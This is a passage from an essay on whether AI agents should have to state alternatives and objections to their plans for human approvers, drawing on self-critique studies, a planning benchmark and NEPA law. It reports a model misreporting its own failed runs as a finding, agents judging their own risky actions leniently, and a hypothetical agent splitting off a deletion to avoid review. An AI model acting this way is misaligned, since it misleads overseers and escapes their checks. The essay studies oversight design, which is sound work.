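The testers could also ask the agent how much double entry it would accept, then try amounts above and below its answer. If it says 30 minutes a day but still chooses the weekend move when double entry would take only 10 minutes, the manager shouldn't use its figure to negotiate a better plan.

A manager reviewing a single plan won't have time to do all this, but the agent's developer could, as could an organisation that approves thousands of similar plans. They would learn how the agent tends to decide when it gets instructions like these, though that wouldn't fully establish what caused one particular plan.

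A good result also would not make the weekend move safe, because the agent might reject the overlap for the reasons it gives and still delete the only copy of the interpreter notes.

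## The case for and against requiring alternatives and objections

An agent can add a rejected alternative and a strongest objection to its plan in a few seconds. The argument for making it do so has five premises:

1. Approvers accept unsound plans partly because the case against those plans is not in front of them.
2. The system that proposes a plan can write a strong case against it.
3. What the system writes is true, or reflects how it chose.
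4. Reading the case against makes approvers refuse more of the unsound plans, and more of those than of the sound ones.
5. The effect lasts after approvers have read hundreds of such statements.

If any of these is false, the rule won't improve approvers' decisions, though it might still improve the plans.

### Missing facts and missing arguments

Approvers make some of their mistakes because they lack information. In the ledger study, people judged requests better when the screen also showed the user's instructions and the agent's history. But they still approved about a third of the unsafe requests, so missing information is only part of the problem.

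The gain in that study came from facts, and an objection can be made without any. The clinic's manager has nothing to check in "The conversion carries some risk." "The old system has 41 fields and the new one has 40" is about as short, and it would lead the manager to ask what happens to the extra field. If the rule is meant to give approvers information they lack, it should require specific facts like these.

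### Can a model criticise its own plan?

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports on six recent models that the research group Epoch AI tested on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, so an agent's criticism of its own plan may also fall short.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models in an earlier round of the tests. Astra limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If a form had asked for the strongest objection to the experiment, Astra would probably have named something else, because it had mistaken the real flaw for a result.

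A model may miss a flaw because it can't recognise it, or because it judges its own work leniently. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. In the simplest case, the error was that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui calculated:

> blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

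A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without built-in reasoning and was 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models could evidently recognise many errors that they left uncorrected in their own answers.

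Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. A required heading such as "Strongest objection" might work like "Wait", because the model would then have to argue against its own plan, but nobody seems to have tested this.

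However, Tsui had planted those errors. When models saw their own errors presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They probably missed some of the rest because they lacked the knowledge to recognise them. For example, an agent that doesn't know what the notes field is for will overlook its loss, whether the plan is its own or another's.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied leniency in work closer to an agent's. They had models rate code changes and actions such as forwarding a confidential email. The code or action appeared either in a new conversation, as material from the user, or in the conversation where the model had just produced it. Ratings were often more favourable in the second case, and every one of the ten models showed this effect on at least some tasks.

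Khullar and colleagues took code changes that either passed or failed their tests, and calculated how often a model rated a randomly chosen working change above a randomly chosen broken one. It did so 99% of the time when it rated its own code in a new conversation, 92% when it rated the code one turn after writing it, and 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. Rating code in the conversation where it was written raised the scores of broken code more than those of working code, which made the model worse at telling them apart. Longer reasoning did not consistently prevent this.

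Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the question followed its own action. Swings in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

Telling a model that it had written something had little effect by itself. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) found a similar result after swapping the names on cybersecurity plans that several models had written. Across 108 comparisons, four models' scores did not change on average when a plan carried the scoring model's own name. Where the work appears in the conversation does seem to matter, and an office can easily change that by giving the finished plan to the same model in a new session and asking for objections there.

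### Leniency or difficulty?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, think that much of models' apparent favouritism towards their own answers comes from hard questions. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to judge answers to it, so if it picks its own wrong answer over a right one, it may only be guessing.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If a judge picks its own wrong answer 40% of the time and the other model's 36% of the time, only the four-point difference counts as self-preference. When they repeated four earlier studies with this comparison, uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant, but some models still favoured their own answers.

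This criticism doesn't reach Khullar and colleagues' main result, because they compared ratings of the same action in two positions.

A new session should help if the problem is leniency, but if the problem is difficulty, the reviewer needs more knowledge or better access to the facts, which a different model won't necessarily have. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text in data that other researchers had used to show that models favour text by models. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that models judging stories favoured their own family only slightly. If models share a taste for each other's writing, a second model may prefer a fluent AI plan to a receptionist's clumsy but better one, as the first would.

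An office also can't count on newer models to be fairer. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse.

An agent can therefore probably write a competent objection about a flaw it has noticed, such as the weakness of a record count, but it cannot do so for flaws it has not noticed, which are the ones an approver most needs to hear about.

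### Truth, discrimination and repetition

The third premise allows either truth or faithfulness because an objection only has to be true, but a stated reason for rejecting an alternative must also be faithful if the manager intends to negotiate over it. Models' stated reasons are only partly faithful.

The rule can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring feasible alternatives to the plan instead of an account of what the agent considered. "Keeping the old copy for a month is also feasible and needs no double entry" is useful even if the agent thought of it a second ago, because the manager can check the claim without knowing what the agent considered. The feasibility requirement also makes it easier to reject a straw alternative, such as copying every record by hand, as a breach of the rule.

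No study has directly tested the fourth premise. The closest experiments point in different directions: an AI devil's advocate made people more cautious in general, while answered objections made messages more persuasive. An organisation that introduces the rule therefore can't be sure of its effect, so it might as well run a seeded test, requiring the entries on only half of its plans at first.

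The risk of persuasion also affects how the form should be worded. Requesting "the strongest objection and your response" encourages the agent to end by rebutting the objection. It would be safer to accept a response only if it comes with something the manager can check, such as the list of matched fields.

Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after dozens of prompts, and reviewers could likewise pay less attention to written objections after reading many of them. The objections could also become uninformative before reviewers tire of them, if an agent writes "some data may not convert correctly" on every migration plan.

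One remedy is to let the agent write "no serious objection found". The manager could then take any objection as a sign that the agent had found a serious one. But an agent could use this option too readily, so somebody would have to compare those entries with what later went wrong.

### Better plans without better approval

Writing down objections could help even if nobody reads them, because the agent might improve its plan. The best evidence comes from *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), which gave six language models 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen and ran their plans through a program that tracked every object's state.

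The program separated two kinds of failure. An immediate failure stops the plan, as when a robot tries to chop a lettuce that is still in the fridge. In a latent failure, every step succeeds but the result is spoiled, as when a robot slices raw chicken and then uses the same unwashed board for salad. Some latent failures are also irreversible, as this one is, because no later step can remove the bacteria from the salad. The clinic's plan has the same sort of failure, since the conversion runs and the record counts match, but the interpreter notes are permanently lost at noon on Monday.

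Lu and colleagues tried two ways of making models check their plans for problems. In the review version, a model wrote a draft, got it back with a checklist of common problems, and produced a corrected plan. In the foresight version, before committing to each step, the model had to simulate it, predict what would change, check for hazards, and revise the step if a check failed. The table shows how many of each model's 100 plans contained at least one failure.

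| Model | Latent: ordinary prompt | Latent: review | Latent: foresight | Irreversible: ordinary prompt | Irreversible: review | Irreversible: foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 14 | 17 | 24 | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 16 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 29 | 24 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 42 | 35 | 36 | 40 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 46 | 43 | 45 | 45 | 43 |
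| Qwen 3.5 27B | 46 | 39 | 37 | 34 | 39 | 37 |

With foresight, the average number of latent failures per plan fell by 69% for GPT-5.4 and 72% for Claude Opus 4.6, the two strongest planners. The weaker models improved much less, and three of them had more plans with an irreversible failure after the review than before.

Lu and colleagues conclude that foresight substantially outperforms review. For the two strongest models, the table shows this advantage only for immediate failures. A low-effort review of the finished draft did about as well against latent or irreversible ones. This matters for approval because someone will notice when an immediate failure stops a plan, but nobody would notice the other failures in time.

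The size of the improvement is uncertain. GPT-5.4 ran with low reasoning effort under the ordinary prompt and high effort under the foresight version, and Claude Opus 4.6 used extended thinking only under the foresight version, so some of the gain may come from extra reasoning. Both prompts also named hazards that the program scored, such as cutting boards, unwashed hands and stoves left on. GPT-5.4's latent failures stayed at 1.1 per plan when it received only the instruction to keep track of the state of the kitchen, but fell to 0.55 when it received only the hazard checks.

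That last comparison suggests that asking an agent "What could go wrong?" will help less than giving it a list of what usually goes wrong in the kind of task it is doing. For database migrations, the list might include fields without a match, backups nobody has tried to restore, and messages sent twice. The list could come from the maker of the booking system, since a clinic can't write it.

Feedback during the work was no substitute. Methods that gave GPT-5.4 the result of each step nearly eliminated immediate failures but raised latent failures from 1.11 per plan to between 1.91 and 1.98. Each step had succeeded, so the feedback contained no sign of trouble. Sunday's record count would likewise give the clinic's agent no sign of trouble.

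Better plans can make up for some harm to the approver's judgment. Suppose 24 of every 100 plans from a clinic's agent would fail irreversibly, the same rate as GPT-5.4's in the kitchen, and the manager approves half of those 24. Then 12 bad plans go ahead. If a review cuts the 24 to 14, only 7 go ahead at the same approval rate. The clinic would be worse off only if the statements led the manager to approve more than 86% of the remaining bad plans. With an agent like Gemini 3 Flash, which had 20 bad plans before the review and 24 after it, the clinic would be worse off even if the manager's judgment stayed the same.

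In the review version, the model had instructions to output the corrected plan without explanation, so the improvement came from the model changing the plan and did not depend on anyone reading an objection. The clinic's agent, by contrast, wrote that a mapping error would be unrecoverable but left the deletion where it was. To produce this benefit, a rule must require the agent to fix what it can and then state any problems that remain.

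That is in tension with the rule's other purpose, because an agent that has fixed every serious flaw it could find will have only minor objections left, and its statement will look like one from an agent that is hiding serious ones.

### A law that requires alternatives

American federal agencies have had a similar duty since 1970. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires an agency to prepare a detailed statement before any major federal action that significantly affects the environment. The statement must describe the action's foreseeable effects, a reasonable range of feasible alternatives, the consequences of doing nothing, and any irreversible commitment of federal resources.

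Courts call this duty procedural because it governs what an agency must examine and disclose, but leaves the decision to the agency. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court considered a proposed ski resort on national forest land. It said that once the Forest Service had followed the procedure, NEPA would have allowed it to approve the resort even if it meant losing the entire local herd of mule deer, though other laws might have protected them.

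An agency can also write a statement that meets the formal requirement but defeats its purpose, by defining its goal so narrowly that no alternative could meet it. In *Simmons v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected a statement about a new reservoir in Illinois because the Corps had assumed that two water users needed a single source, which excluded any combination of smaller ones. The clinic's agent could do the same by describing its task as "moving to the new system in one weekend", which would rule out any alternative with an overlap between the old and new systems.

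*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) made environmental impact statements harder to challenge. A federal agency had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages before approving an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court overturned the approval, partly because the agency had not fully analysed the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. It held that the agency did not have to analyse the effects of separate projects, and that courts must defer substantially to agencies' choices about a statement's scope and detail.

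The Court added that a deficient statement can justify overturning an approval only if there is some reason to think that the agency might have refused the project had it written a fuller one. This test resembles counterfactual sensitivity, since it depends on whether better information would have changed the decision. Awkwardly, the more firmly an agency has made up its mind, the harder it is for an opponent to show that a fuller statement would have mattered.

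It is hard to establish whether NEPA changes decisions. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that little information existed on the costs and benefits of NEPA reviews, and that accounts of the benefits were mostly qualitative. One benefit it listed was finding problems early in a project's design, which is similar to the kitchen result with language models.

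Counting how often agencies change their proposals after writing a statement wouldn't show whether the requirement works, because officials who know they will have to describe the alternatives may drop their worst ideas before they write anything. An agency that always approves its original proposal could be treating the statement as a formality, or it could have learned to propose better projects.

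Under NEPA, unlike in the clinic, outsiders can also comment on a draft statement and sue over a final one, so the agency has to expect hostile readers. The manager may be the only person who ever reads the agent's objection. If much of NEPA's effect has come from lawsuits, its record gives little support to a rule without them. *Seven County* weakened the pressure from lawsuits and might have helped show how much it mattered, but the White House withdrew its government-wide NEPA regulations in the same year, so the cause of any later change will be hard to identify.

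### Who writes, when, and for which plans

The rule can take several forms, which cost different amounts and address different failures.

| Design | Main cost | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the objections along with its plan | A few more lines to read | The agent noticed a risk or an option but left it out |
| The same model writes them in a new session | Another run, and passing on the files | The model is lenient towards work it has just done |
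| A second model writes them | More computing, more false alarms, and wider access to records | The first model tends to make a mistake that the second does not |
| The approver writes one objection before seeing the AI's | A few minutes of attention | The agent lacks local knowledge |
| The rule covers every action | Constant interruption | A harmful step looks routine |
| The rule covers only irreversible plans | Some plans wrongly escape | Approvers tire, and the objections become boilerplate |

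A new session is the easiest improvement, but it discards what the agent learned while planning. If the agent tried to export a field and failed, the plan may not mention it, and a fresh copy of the model would then have no record of the failure. Passing on the session log would solve that problem. But it might bring back some of the leniency if the log appeared as the model's own earlier turns, so the office should supply it as a document.

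A second model needs access to the same facts as the first, and at the clinic that means letting another system read patient records. That extra access is justified only if the two models miss different flaws in a plan. An office can test this by giving both models old plans with known flaws. Two models that each miss 20 of 100 flaws will together miss 4 if their mistakes are unrelated and 20 if their mistakes are identical.

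Asking the manager to write first keeps the agent's objection from influencing the manager's own ideas. Someone who has just read about mismatched record counts will probably think of other problems with counting. A manager who hasn't read the objection yet might write "reception could lose something they rely on". The agent's objection would then explain why Sunday's check couldn't detect such a loss. Neither statement identifies the interpreter notes, but together they give the manager a good reason to call reception. The screen should ask for only one objection, because struggling to find several can make people more confident in a plan. It should also accept "I can't think of one".

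The time the rule takes depends mostly on how many plans it covers. Suppose an office approves 200 plans a week. Three minutes of extra reading on each would take ten hours. If 5% of the plans are irreversible, spending 20 minutes on each of those alone, long enough for a pre-mortem, would take three hours and 20 minutes. NEPA also reserves its full review for a small share of actions. By the 2014 report's estimate, about 95% of reviews used an exemption for routine kinds of action, and fewer than 1% led to a full statement.

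A narrow rule works only if someone recognises which plans are irreversible. The agent shouldn't make that judgment alone, since the clinic's agent described the deletion as a way to keep staff out of the wrong system. Software can flag commands that delete, pay, publish or send, but it will miss some cases where the harm depends on context, such as a test reminder that goes to real patients. The check also has to cover the whole job. Otherwise the agent could submit the move as one plan and the deletion a week later as minor housekeeping. Courts do not let agencies avoid NEPA review by splitting a project this way.

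The threshold can also improve plans. Agencies often add protective measures to a project so that its effects are no longer significant and it needs no full statement. Similarly, if keeping the old copy for a month would spare an agent the extra entries and the wait for a careful review, an agent built to finish quickly has a reason to keep it, whatever it believes about the notes.
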